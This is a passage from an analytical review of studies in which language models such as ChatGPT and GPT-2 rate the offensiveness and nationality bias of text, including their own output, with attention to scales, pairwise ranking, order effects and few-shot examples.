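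The scale may explain many of the 3s. It runs from friendly to offensive, so a text that mixes compliments with insults, as lists of stereotypes often do, naturally falls at the midpoint. The 3s may also reflect a general tendency for scores to cluster when texts are scored one at a time. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to score political texts from 1 to 9. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave either a 1 or an 8 to most of the campaign advertisements it rated for negativity. None of the models' score distributions matched the one the researchers derived from human comparisons of the same texts.

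Zhu, Wang and Liu then added two scored examples to the prompt. Most scores were still 3, but more texts got a 4 or a 5. ChatGPT gave these higher scores to texts about 27 countries at temperature 0, 28 at 0.3, 24 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.9, a total of 99 of the 780 texts (about 13%). The countries were mainly African, including Chad, the Central African Republic and Mauritania, and most were very poor or at war. The researchers took this as a sign that ChatGPT could recognise nationality bias in its texts after seeing a few examples.

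### What the examples may have taught

The example with a score of 5 describes a people whom others see as conservative Muslims and as victims of war and terrorism. It calls their country one of the poorest in the world and mentions the Taliban. It also says they are commonly believed to be belligerent, religiously extreme and "culturally backward", and attributes this stereotype to wars, terrorist attacks and media coverage. The example with a score of 1 describes a people who love art and good food and whom others see as cultured, hospitable, well educated and disciplined.

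These examples showed ChatGPT that it could use the ends of the scale, which may be all it needed to move away from 3. They also showed what kind of text belongs at each end, but ambiguously. From a single text, ChatGPT could not tell whether the reason for the 5 was the contempt in "culturally backward" or the references to war and poverty. Rating by contempt would identify insults, while rating by references to war and poverty would flag texts about poor countries at war, even sympathetic ones.

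The countries that ChatGPT flagged are the ones that a rater looking for war and poverty would pick. But ChatGPT may also have written more contemptuous texts about those countries, so the pattern doesn't show whether it was rating contempt or hardship. The researchers could have tested this by giving a score of 5 to an example that described a rich people as arrogant and greedy. If ChatGPT had then flagged mainly texts about rich countries, it would have been taking its criterion from the examples. The paper gives only one pair of examples, so its few-shot result is weak evidence that ChatGPT could recognize any of its own bias before it saw them.

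The examples cannot explain the whole pattern. The prompt for pairwise comparison contained none, and ChatGPT still tended to place texts about African countries towards the offensive end.

### The best and worst of four

People also ranked the 780 Chinese texts to provide a reference. Comparing every pair would have taken 303,810 comparisons, so the researchers used best-worst scaling. Annotators saw four texts at a time and picked the most offensive and the friendliest.

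If the annotator picks A as the most offensive of four texts and D as the friendliest, then A is more offensive than B, C and D, and both B and C are more offensive than D. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. The researchers made 2,340 sets of four, in which each text appeared at least 12 times. This gave 11,700 pairs, about 4% of all possible pairs.

The five pairs are not independent. An annotator who wrongly picks a text as the most offensive of the four can get three pairs wrong at once, so 11,700 pairs derived this way contain less information than 11,700 separate judgements.

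Even so, there is good evidence for best-worst scaling. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared it with an ordinary rating scale for judging how positive or negative a phrase is, and found it significantly more reliable with the same total number of annotations.

In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) had annotators compare 6,000 Reddit comments for offensiveness. They point out that annotators become desensitised, so a moderately offensive comment may no longer seem offensive at all after several vicious ones, but an annotator can still tell which of two comments is worse. To check reliability, the team repeatedly split the annotations randomly in half and calculated scores from each half. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average.

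Zhu, Wang and Liu took their procedure from *Quantifying Intimacy in Language* (Pei and Jurgens, 2020), in which two annotators ranked 2,397 questions by intimacy. The annotators' agreement was only 0.55 on a statistic similar to kappa, but scores from two random halves of the data correlated at 0.78. Pei and Jurgens explain that agreement tends to look low in this kind of task because annotators have to choose at random when all four questions in a set are equally impersonal, and they often choose differently. This lowers the agreement statistic but doesn't harm the ranking, since random choices give the questions similar scores, as they should.

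By this standard, the kappa of 0.729 between the human annotators who read ChatGPT's texts is high. The three annotators, two women and a man, had master's degrees in linguistics. Two of them annotated each set. In the first seven rounds they discussed and corrected their disagreements, and in the other nine a third annotator decided. If the researchers calculated kappa after the corrections, it overstates how well the annotators agreed independently. The human ratings used as the reference also reflect the views of only three readers of Chinese. People in the 195 countries that the texts describe might have ranked the texts differently.

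### From choices to scores

To turn the pairs into a ranking, the researchers used a model named after the psychologist Duncan Luce. It gives each text i a positive score πᵢ and assumes that the chance of an annotator finding text i friendlier than text j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, B beats C in three out of four, and nobody compares A with C. Scores of 9, 3 and 1 fit these results, because 9 / (9 + 3) and 3 / (3 + 1) are both 0.75. The scores also predict that A would beat C in 90% of comparisons, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. The model can therefore place all 780 texts on one scale even though annotators compared only a small fraction of the pairs. A text's score also rises more when it beats a friendly text than when it beats a hostile one.

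The model assumes Luce's axiom, which states that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available (*Modelling rankings in R*, 2018). The assumption would fail if, for example, annotators judged a mild insult more leniently when it appeared beside a text about terrorism.

With hundreds of texts, a program has to search for the scores. Zhu, Wang and Liu used an algorithm called iterative Luce spectral ranking, which Lucas Maystre and Matthias Grossglauser published in 2015. It works like a marker that moves from text to text, always from the loser of a comparison to the winner. Over many moves, the marker spends most of its time on the friendliest texts, and the share of time it spends on each text becomes that text's score. The program then uses the latest scores to reweight each comparison and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.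 The final scores are those that make the annotators' choices most probable. *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) gives the general version for choices among any number of items, in which an item's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores in the set.

### Agreement with people

ChatGPT received the 11,700 pairs one at a time. It was told that it was a responsible expert annotator and had to choose the friendlier, less offensive text in each pair, with no option to declare a tie. Its task differed somewhat from that of the human annotators, who had seen four texts at a time. Models can also do the four-text task. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), GPT-4 picked the best and worst of four historical texts, and its choices agreed with each of two people's at a kappa of 0.41.

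The researchers compared ChatGPT's choices with the human ones on 2,695 pairs. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers), precision and recall were all 0.746. If each answer is correct for about half the pairs, ChatGPT made the same choice as people in about 75% of them. Chance agreement is then 50%, so kappa is (0.746 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.49.

The researchers also trained four small Chinese language models, versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on 8,000 of the pairs. These classifiers had F1 scores between 0.485 and 0.520. The paper describes ChatGPT as much more accurate than traditional supervised learning, but these classifiers had learned almost nothing, since random guessing would score about 0.50.

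Such models can usually learn this kind of task. Hada and colleagues trained BERT on their Reddit comments, and its scores for unseen comments correlated with human scores at 0.87. A version of RoBERTa reached the same correlation when rating the intimacy of questions. Licht and colleagues found that small models trained on as few as 1,000 pairs could match or outperform much larger prompted models. In the nationality experiment, each text occurs in about 30 pairs. If the pairs were divided at random, a classifier would have seen nearly every text about 20 times in training and could have done well just by memorizing which texts tended to win. The classifier's failure therefore suggests a fault in the training set-up, and comparing ChatGPT with it provides little evidence about ChatGPT's ability.

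The researchers also found a significant positive rank correlation between the final scores from humans and those from ChatGPT's Chinese comparisons, and concluded that humans and ChatGPT "have a consistent view of the final results". A significant correlation can still be weak, since with 195 countries a correlation of about 0.14 is significant at the usual 5% level. But the final scores may agree better than the single choices do, because each text has some 30 comparisons and random mistakes partly cancel out.

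The result shows that a model can rank its own texts moderately well by human standards even though it gives most of them the same score. The experiment does not support calling this "self-awareness", because the prompt did not tell ChatGPT who had written the texts, and there were no texts by another writer, which ChatGPT might have ranked equally well.

### Agreement with itself

The paper's table lists a kappa of 0.729 for humans and kappas of up to 0.850 for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figures measure self-consistency, so they don't show that it agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. ChatGPT compared every pair of texts three times, twice in the same order and once in reverse, and the researchers calculated how often its answers matched. The last row below comes from the F1 score, and the percentages assume chance agreement of 50%.

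| Comparison | Kappa | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators with each other, Chinese | 0.729 | about 86%, if calculated on pairs |
| ChatGPT with itself, Chinese, same order | 0.850 | about 93% |
| ChatGPT with itself, Chinese, order reversed | 0.609 | about 80% |
| ChatGPT with itself, English, same order | 0.748 | about 87% |
| ChatGPT with itself, English, order reversed | 0.549 | about 77% |
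| ChatGPT with human annotators, Chinese | about 0.49 | about 75% |

When ChatGPT saw the same Chinese pair again in the same order, it changed its choice about 7% of the time, compared with about 20% when the order was reversed. It agreed with people 75% of the time, not far below the roughly 80% of the time it agreed with itself across the two orders. Much of its disagreement with people may therefore come from inconsistency rather than a different idea of what is offensive.

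The researchers combined the three rounds by majority vote, which did little to remove the effect of order. Two of the three rounds used the same order, so they outvoted the reversed round whenever they agreed. In Chinese, the reversed round could decide only about 7% of pairs. If the texts were ordered at random, the effect would mostly add noise to the ranking, but it would favour any texts that happened to appear in the better position more often.

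The order of the options also affects later models' choices. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the answer shown first in 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1 mini did so in 17, which could be chance. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries of a news article. Swapping the order of the summaries changed which one was preferred in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt. The summaries were very similar and equally long, so choosing between them was probably harder than choosing between two lists of stereotypes.

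Zarei and colleagues found that models more often favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of model and layout. This held whether the article came before or after the summaries, so the favoured position was not always the first. They reduced the effect of order by 44% to 65% by letting the models answer "equal" and having them judge the summaries criterion by criterion before deciding. Zhu, Wang and Liu had made ChatGPT pick a winner even when it had little reason to prefer either text.

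A researcher can also correct for order afterwards. Licht and colleagues showed their models each pair in different orders and averaged the probabilities of the answers, which gives each order the same weight. According to *DIAL* (2026), Luce-type models can also include a term for presentation order, which separates the estimated advantage of a position from the scores of the texts.

### Rich countries, poor countries and two languages

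At all four temperatures, the human annotators ranked texts about richer countries as friendlier. They did the same for countries with a higher Human Development Index (a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy) and for happier countries in the World Happiness Report. ChatGPT's ranking of the Chinese texts showed these links at only some of the temperatures.

This is a bias in how the texts portray nationalities, and other tests of ChatGPT have found a similar pattern. *ChatGPT Exhibits Bias Toward Developed Countries Over Developing Ones* compared its descriptions of the ten countries with the highest Human Development Index and the ten with the lowest. Descriptions of all 20 were generally positive, but those of the highly developed countries were more positive. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes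 an audit of 20.3 million queries in which ChatGPT compared places. ChatGPT tended to choose richer regions as "better", "smarter" or "happier", and ranked almost all low-income countries near the bottom for how smart their people are.

The audit also suggests a less flattering explanation for ChatGPT's agreement with the annotators. If ChatGPT tends to favour rich places in any comparison, it could rank a text about poverty and war as less friendly whether or not the text is insulting. Masking names would not prevent this, because the poverty and war would still be in the text. The annotators may have relied on the same cues. A test with sympathetic descriptions of poor countries and contemptuous descriptions of rich ones could separate the effect of a text's subject from the effect of its tone.

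ChatGPT's Chinese and English results were almost uncorrelated. The researchers take this to mean that the same model may hold different views in different languages. But ChatGPT rated Chinese texts in Chinese and English texts in English, so the texts differed as well as the language of the rating. The Chinese text about Americans praises their confidence, optimism and love of freedom, while the English one lists ten faults, including that they are "loud and obnoxious" and "uneducated and unintelligent". Even a rater with the same standard in both languages would rank these two texts very differently.

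The form of the English text may also have contributed to the difference in ratings. The Chinese text presents its claims as what people think, while the English list states each fault as a fact, and only the question shows that it is a stereotype. The rating prompt left out the question, so ChatGPT received ten plain insults. Translating each set and having ChatGPT rate it in both languages could have shown whether the texts or the ratings caused the difference. No person rated the English texts, so it is also unknown whether ChatGPT's English ranking agrees with human judgement.

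The near-zero correlation is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that texts about African countries looked more biased than others in both languages. Both can be true only if results for other countries differ strongly between the languages, or if the African pattern is weak in one of them.

### Ranking without a threshold

ChatGPT's direct scores and its ranking do not contradict each other, since a reader can call 780 mild texts neutral and still say which are milder. Direct scoring hid the differences because the scale had only five points and ChatGPT mostly used one of them.

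Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, can recover some of this hidden information without comparisons. Suppose a model gives one text a 70% probability of a 3 and a 30% probability of a 4, and another text 90% for a 3 and 10% for a 2. It will usually print 3 for both, but the weighted averages are 3.3 and 2.9. Licht and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons gave better measurements than the printed scores, and that weighted averages were better still. Direct scoring can therefore fail to distinguish texts because it uses only the printed digit.

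A ranking, however, cannot show whether any of the texts is offensive. In Luce's formula, only the ratio between scores matters. Texts with scores of 9 and 3 have the same chances against each other as texts with scores of 900 and 300, so no fixed point on the scale separates offensive texts from inoffensive ones. A set of compliments and a set of slurs could produce identical rankings, and if the researchers had called the lowest-ranked tenth offensive, they would have flagged 78 texts in either case. *Quite Good, but Not Enough* acknowledges that its method needs a threshold from elsewhere to classify a text as biased.

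A ranking also cannot show whether a newer model writes less offensive text, because some text always comes last. A researcher would have to compare the old and new texts with each other, and even then would learn only which model's texts were milder, not whether they were acceptable.

People can set the threshold after the comments are ranked. Hada and colleagues divided their scale into five equal parts and read comments from each. The comments were mostly supportive at the bottom, mostly neutral in the middle and mostly offensive in the top two parts. A moderator could then choose a strict or lenient cut-off. Rankings by models can be useful for this too. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) cites work by Akben and Satko, who turned a model's comparisons into harmfulness scores and detected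 hate speech more accurately than with zero-shot prompting.

Researchers can also tie a model's ratings to a scale that people have already established. *Rating the Raters* (2026) calculates hate speech scores for comments from people's answers to questions such as whether a comment insults or dehumanises its target. It then keeps these scores fixed while it estimates how strictly each model rates. Zhu, Wang and Liu could have used a simpler method, in which ChatGPT compared its own texts with a few that people had already judged to be barely offensive. The number it ranked as more offensive than these would have been an estimate of how many of the 780 were offensive.

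## What did other tests of self-rating find?

Researchers had tried having language models check the kind of text they write before the nationality experiment. The idea dates from 2021, when researchers were working with GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the model behind ChatGPT. Both had learned from web text that included a good deal of abuse, and both sometimes produced abuse. A model that can write insults must have learned the words and phrases used in them, so perhaps it could also recognise insults.

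Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021), in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, tested GPT-3 on YouTube and Reddit comments that crowd workers had labelled. They used a zero-shot prompt to ask, yes or no, whether a comment was sexist or, in a separate run, racist. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Guessing would have reached 50%, because half of the comments in each run were harmless.

GPT-3 did much better when the prompt contained one sexist, one racist and one harmless comment, each with its label. It then separated racist comments from harmless ones with 83% accuracy, and sexist comments from harmless ones with 85% accuracy. Labelling every comment harmless would have given 67% accuracy on these sets. Kappa, calculated from the published precision and recall, is about 0.66 for both.

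The 2022 version of the paper adds that if models can identify abusive language, they "could also potentially self-police". This was a conjecture, since people had written all the comments in the test.

### Self-diagnosis

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used text that a model had written. In their method, self-diagnosis, the prompt consists of the text and a question about whether it contains some attribute, such as "a threat" or "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The prompt stops where the answer should begin. GPT-2 was not a chatbot and might have continued with almost anything, so the researchers did not let it write an answer. They took the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word and calculated

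p(y | x) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where x is the text and y the attribute. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 6%, "No" 2% and all other words together 92%, the score is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. Like the weighted averages that Licht and colleagues used, the score retains information that a printed answer would lose.

The researchers tested six attributes, including toxicity, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. For each one, they took 20,000 sentences written by GPT-2, half with the attribute and half without, and checked how often a model's score classified a sentence correctly. The smallest of four versions of GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest, GPT2-XL, was right 72.7% of the time on average. The largest version of Google's T5 model reached 87.3%.

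The labels for these sentences all came from Perspective API, an automatic classifier that scores text for toxicity and related attributes, and not from people. The accuracy figures therefore measure a language model's agreement with another program, which had faults of its own. For example, Perspective API gave a passage that ended "I'm not a big shot" a 76.2% probability of being a threat.

Schick and colleagues also had crowd workers judge GPT2-XL's continuations of 100 prompts. On average across the six attributes, people found the attribute in 25.2% of the continuations, while Perspective API detected it in 43.8%, so a model that agreed perfectly with Perspective API would have flagged far more text than people did.

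The correlations also leave it uncertain how well GPT2-XL agreed with people. Its toxicity scores correlated with the classifier's at 0.64, and in an earlier check the classifier's correlation with people was 0.65. If the errors in the two comparisons were unrelated, GPT2-XL's correlation with people would be about 0.64 × 0.65 = 0.42. It could be higher if GPT2-XL's scores reflected the same features of a text as people's ratings did, but the experiment did not measure this.

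The sentences were also unusually easy to tell apart, because the researchers had chosen only the 10,000 that the classifier scored highest for each attribute and the 10,000 that it scored lowest. A model that checks its ordinary output also has to judge the less clear cases in between.

Most of the models were not rating their own text either. GPT-2 had written all the sentences, so T5's 87.3% is its accuracy on another model's text. Schick and colleagues note in a footnote that they also use the term self-diagnosis when one version of a model analyses another version's output, such as a large GPT-2 analysing the output of a small one. If the smallest GPT-2 did write the sentences, it was the only model in the test that rated its own text, and it performed at chance. The results support the idea that larger models recognise toxic text better, but they provide little evidence about how well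 models rate their own text.

A second experiment used the model's knowledge to change its output. Self-diagnosis only works on finished text, and discarding bad sentences is wasteful if a model produces many of them. Schick and colleagues therefore calculated each next word's probability twice, once normally and once after an introduction that encouraged, for example, rude text. If the introduction made a word more probable, they reduced its normal probability. For a word that rose from 10% to 16%, a moderate setting of the method multiplied the normal probability by e^(−50 × 0.06), or about 0.05. They then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1.

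At a stronger setting, the method halved the average share of GPT2-XL's continuations in which crowd workers found a given attribute, from 25.2% to 12.7%. Their ratings confirmed that the model's own probabilities contained usable information about offensive text. Some of that information was simple, though, since a list of 403 banned words lowered the average rate that Perspective API measured from 39.4% to 27.2%, while the method at its mildest setting lowered it to 28.8%.

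### Where small models failed

*Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language*, by Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues from Amazon and the University of North Carolina, reports less favourable results. The researchers gave language models four tasks: diagnosis (is there bias in the text?), identification (which kind of group does it concern?), extraction (which passage is biased?) and rephrasing (how could one say it without the bias?). The texts were Reddit posts written by people, so the study tests an ability that self-rating requires, but not self-rating itself. The researchers used "bias" to mean abuse directed at a group, which is closer to offensiveness than to a systematic difference between portrayals.

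The model for the first three tasks was GPT-Neo, an open imitation of the smaller versions of GPT-3. On the diagnosis task, it classified 42.1% of 1,209 posts correctly with a zero-shot prompt. Always answering "no" would have scored 51%. When the researchers left out the question and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly after the post, accuracy rose to 50.3%. With labelled examples, accuracy reached 53.0% at best.

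GPT-Neo was not much smaller than GPT2-XL, which had reached 72.7% in the self-diagnosis test. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the texts explain part of the difference, because theirs were real posts, while the self-diagnosis test used sentences that a classifier had picked for being extreme. The question put to GPT-Neo was also vaguer, since it covered "bias" of any kind, whereas each self-diagnosis question described a single attribute.

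The cut-off differed too. Bauer and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a yes, while Schick and colleagues used 1,000 labelled sentences to choose their cut-off. With an unsuitable cut-off, a model can rank texts sensibly and still label many of them wrongly, as ChatGPT did with toxic comments. The cut-off may therefore explain some of GPT-Neo's failure, though an accuracy below 50% suggests that a better one would have helped little.

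GPT-Neo had to choose among 11 categories, and its accuracy varied widely between them. With a zero-shot prompt, it chose correctly for 59% to 75% of the posts about political affiliation, depending on the type of prompt, and for 5% to 20% of those about gender. It was never right about posts on sexuality, age, nationality, ethnicity or disability. A model that answers "political affiliation" to nearly everything would produce much the same pattern. The wording of the prompt could trigger that answer. Among prompts that had the model complete a sentence, those that scored above 80% on political posts all contained the word "bias", and those that scored below 10% all contained "toxicity".

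Five labelled examples raised accuracy on nationality to between 25% and 40%. But the researchers took these examples from the same broad family of categories as the correct answer, which narrowed the possible answers.

In extraction, the passages GPT-Neo selected only partly matched those people had marked, with a word-overlap F1 of about 41% without examples and 52% with them. Rephrasing went worst, with most of the rewritten passages still biased, including those by GPT-J, a larger model the researchers added for this task. The highest word-overlap F1 with people's rewrites was about 31%. Returning the original passage unchanged would have scored 49.9%, because people usually changed only part of it, so this measure is a poor test of whether bias is gone.

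These models had learned only to continue text, whereas OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to follow instructions, so their failures do not show that ChatGPT would fail. The failures still count against the argument that a model able to produce abuse must be able to recognise it.

### ChatGPT on 8,270 of its own sentences

In a study similar to the nationality experiment, GPT-3.5 again both wrote and rated the text. Das, Rahgouy and colleagues (2024), in *Offensive Lang*, collected 8,270 sentences by ChatGPT about 38 groups of people, defined by traits such as religion, disability, diet and occupation. The sentences averaged about 12 words and did not rely on crude language. A typical one is "You're pretty smart for a woman". Three crowd workers labelled each sentence as offensive or not offensive, and the researchers took the majority label. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled the same sentences using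 a zero-shot prompt that named the group and defined "offensive" as rude in a way that shows a lack of respect.

ChatGPT's label matched the human label for 73.3% of the 8,270 sentences. Labelling every sentence "offensive" would have matched the human label for 78.9%, because humans had given 6,522 of the sentences that label.

This comparison assumes that the 6,522 labels are the human ones. Das and colleagues do not state this, but the only combined labels they describe are the majority labels of the crowd workers, so it is the likeliest reading. (Their introduction gives 6,616 offensive sentences instead. That is also the size of the set they used for training classifiers, so it looks like a slip.)

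The paper reports neither a kappa between ChatGPT and people nor the share of sentences that ChatGPT flagged, which is needed to calculate one. If ChatGPT flagged the same share as people did, the labels would divide roughly as follows.

| | People: offensive | People: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: offensive | 5,418 | 1,104 |
| ChatGPT: not offensive | 1,104 | 644 |

Chance agreement would be 0.789² + 0.211², or about 0.667, and kappa would be (0.733 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667), or about 0.2. ChatGPT would have flagged 83% of the offensive sentences (its sensitivity) but passed only 37% of the inoffensive ones (its specificity). Of the 1,748 sentences it passed, people would have called 1,104 offensive.

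Kappa would be higher if ChatGPT had flagged fewer sentences than people did, but with 73.3% agreement it could not exceed about 0.45. This limit also holds if the 6,522 labels turn out to be ChatGPT's, because swapping the two annotators does not change kappa. The crowd workers had an average kappa of 0.54 with each other, so ChatGPT agreed with people less than they agreed among themselves, even though it had the easier task of matching a majority.

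GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached a kappa of about 0.49 for "offensive" on the political comments that Li and colleagues used. The lower agreement in Das and colleagues' test does not prove that ChatGPT was lenient toward its own sentences, because implied insults are harder to judge than open ones and the test did not include similar sentences by another writer. Leniency would also require ChatGPT to miss more offensive sentences than it wrongly flagged, and the overall match of 73.3% does not show which error was more common.

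The published examples contain both kinds of error. One sentence, with waitresses as the target group, was "I don't like the way you cleared the table; it was too abrupt." People called it offensive and ChatGPT did not. Asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sentence did not appear overtly offensive and only expressed dissatisfaction with how someone had cleared a table. But the prompt's definition did not require offence to be overt, and a waitress might well find the remark disrespectful.

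People found "South Asians are so religious; do you pray multiple times a day?" inoffensive, but ChatGPT flagged it, explaining that it generalised about a group and included an intrusive question.

The two cases suggest that ChatGPT responded to generalisations about a group, while the crowd workers responded to the tone one person takes with another. Other examples fit this only loosely. ChatGPT did not flag a joke about tall people needing large umbrellas, which people had found offensive, but it flagged a remark that vegetarians are too sensitive about their diet, which people had not found offensive. Das and colleagues printed only 12 comparisons, five of them disagreements, so any pattern could be accidental. ChatGPT's explanations are also weak evidence, because it generated them after the label and they may not describe how it produced the label.

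### How much can a model agree with people who disagree?

Human disagreement limits the score that even an ideal judge could reach. The limit may be lower for text by chatbots, as Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Just Say No* when they built a dataset called ToxiChat. They took 2,000 Reddit conversations and had two models, GPT-3 and DialoGPT (a chatbot trained on Reddit threads), each add a reply. Five crowd workers then marked which comments and replies were offensive.

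The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.45 for the comments by people and 0.32 for the replies by chatbots. If alpha is read as the correlation between two annotators, a judge that perfectly matched their shared opinion would correlate with any one of them at the square root of alpha, which is about 0.67 for the human comments and 0.57 for the chatbot replies. Comparing the judge with the average of the five annotators' ratings would raise these limits to about 0.90 and 0.84.

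Baheti and colleagues think the difference arose because chatbot replies were more often incoherent. It is hard to tell whether a remark is insulting when its meaning is unclear. The crowd workers judged about 25% of DialoGPT's replies and 12.5% of GPT-3's to be implausible in context.

The replies were also less often offensive than the human comments, which may also have contributed. The crowd workers' combined labels marked 389 of GPT-3's 2,000 replies and 179 of DialoGPT's as offensive, about 14% in total. Like kappa, alpha tends to fall when one label is rare, even if the annotators are just as skilled. If annotators each recognise 70% of offensive texts and wrongly flag 5% of the others, their kappa is about 0.48 when 30% of the texts are offensive but 0.42 when 14% are.

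The chatbots' insults also contained fewer swear words, which gave annotators fewer obvious cues and more room to disagree. About 66% of the offensive comments by Reddit users included a term from a list of crude expressions, compared with 40% of GPT-3's offensive replies and 3% of DialoGPT's. DialoGPT's developers had removed conversations with offensive phrases from its training data, which reduced its swearing but did not stop it from insulting people.

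Incoherence is much less of a problem in ChatGPT's text, so the low agreement in ToxiChat may not apply to it. Annotators agreed more in the nationality experiment and in *Offensive Lang*. The kappa in *Offensive Lang* was 0.54, so by the same square-root rule an ideal judge could reach about 0.73 with a single annotator and somewhat more with the majority of three. GPT-3.5's kappa was at most about 0.45, so human disagreement explains only part of the gap between it and the crowd workers.

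The labels in that collection were hard to predict. Das and colleagues trained seven classifiers on them, and the best reached an average F1 of only 0.53 across the two labels. Three scored the same as a program that calls every sentence offensive. If GPT-3.5 flagged the same share of sentences as people did, its average F1 was about 0.60, so it may have outperformed all seven classifiers without training on the labels.

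ToxiChat also contains replies that are offensive only in context. A reply such as "I agree completely" is harmless by itself but may be offensive after a racist comment. When Reddit users agreed with an offensive comment, the crowd workers labelled 90.7% of their replies offensive. GPT-3 and DialoGPT were each almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one. A chatbot that rates its replies without the preceding conversation will rate many such agreements as harmless.

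### Ratings of jokes and bots

ChatGPT revived the hope that a model could judge its own output for offensiveness. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, argues that generators need a final check on what they produce, and that a list of banned words cannot provide it. Such a list blocks harmless words that contain a slur and misses insults made of ordinary words. In one of Veale's examples, a simple bot tweeted that it had become "as emotional as a woman" after reading *Hamlet*. No word in the tweet would trigger a filter, but ChatGPT pointed out the stereotype behind it when asked.

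Veale's case depends on this ability to explain. People generally find it easier to understand a joke than to invent one, and Veale thinks language models are likewise better at analysing offensive humour than at writing jokes. A rater that gives reasons, unlike a bare score or a platform's standard notice, would also let people argue with its decision.

Veale also asked ChatGPT for numerical ratings. It gave another bot's tweet, which described colours with phrases like "redneck-red", a 6 or 7 out of 10 for offensiveness. Veale concedes that this may seem too high, but counts it as agreement with Twitter, which had penalised the bot for the tweet. ChatGPT gave a joke about the Irish famine an 8 or 9. Veale, who is Irish, was amused by the joke and disagreed with the rating, but respected ChatGPT's reasoning.

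These conversations show that GPT-3.5 could detect an insult that contained no swear word and describe how it worked. They don't test self-policing, because ChatGPT wrote none of the texts. The tweets came from simple template-filling bots, and the jokes came from Reddit. Veale had no panel of annotators to compare the ratings with. Somebody might object to any of the texts, so ChatGPT could have earned the same praise by finding fault with everything it received. Several questions encouraged this by asking outright whether the writer was being offensive.

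## What do examples and wording change in the scores?

ChatGPT might have given lower ratings to the texts Veale showed it if the questions had been more neutral. Scored examples can also change ratings, as they did in the nationality experiment and the early test of GPT-3, but neither result shows what the model learned from the examples.

### What a scored example can do

An example may help just by showing which answers are possible. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with examples whose labels were picked at random, either from the task's own labels or from unrelated English words. Models that had to generate a label did 5 to 16 percentage points better with the task's own labels, so seeing the possible answers helped even when the examples didn't show which label suited which text.

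An example can also show a model what the numbers on a scale mean. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10. A verdict counted as correct only if the best answer alone got the highest score, which happened for 71.7% of the questions. Accuracy rose by one to two percentage points when the prompt also contained a scored answer to another question. An example from a different category of question helped as much as one from the same category, so GPT-5.4 probably used it to calibrate the scale rather than to learn what a good answer on that subject looks like.

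This benefit was no larger than the margin of error, and it disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each answer. Even with averaging, adding one sentence on what to look for, such as whether an answer refuses a harmful request, raised accuracy by 2.1 points. These were judgements of quality, and the results may differ for offensiveness.

Examples can convey a definition that the prompt never states. If they rate "Velonians are lazy" 5 and "The mayor is lazy" 1, a model could infer that only insults to a whole group count as offensive. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task learning, because the model learns from the examples how texts map to labels. In task recognition, the examples only indicate which familiar task this is, and the model applies what it learned in training. Chatbots are trained on a great deal of discussion about offensive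 language, so a few examples may only activate ideas the model already has.

Finally, examples can bias answers towards the labels they contain. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative. When most of the examples were positive, the model answered "positive" more often, and when there were two of each, it favoured the label that came up near the end. In a test of sorting texts by topic, adding a single example even lowered average accuracy, from 36.0% to 25.9%.

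A researcher can separate these effects by changing the examples and rating the same texts again.

| What the examples may do | Change to make | Result if this is the main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Show the possible answers | Shuffle the scores among the examples | The benefit remains |
| Fix the ends of the scale | Use scored texts on another subject | The benefit remains |
| Convey a definition | Write the definition out instead | The benefit remains |
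| Pull answers towards their scores | Show mostly high scores, then mostly low ones | Ratings rise, then fall |

A stricter test reverses the labels. Suppose a model labels 90% of comments correctly, and a researcher adds examples with insults labeled inoffensive and compliments labeled offensive. The model's accuracy stays at 90% if it ignores the examples and falls to 10% if it follows them completely. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, even when every example had the wrong label. The examples disrupted what the models had learned in training but did not replace it. Larger models from other families could follow the reversed labels.

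*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions weakened their ability to follow examples whose labels contradict what they learned earlier. Chatbots have had such training, so a few examples may do little to change what they treat as offensive, though the models tested are now old.

### An old score in the prompt

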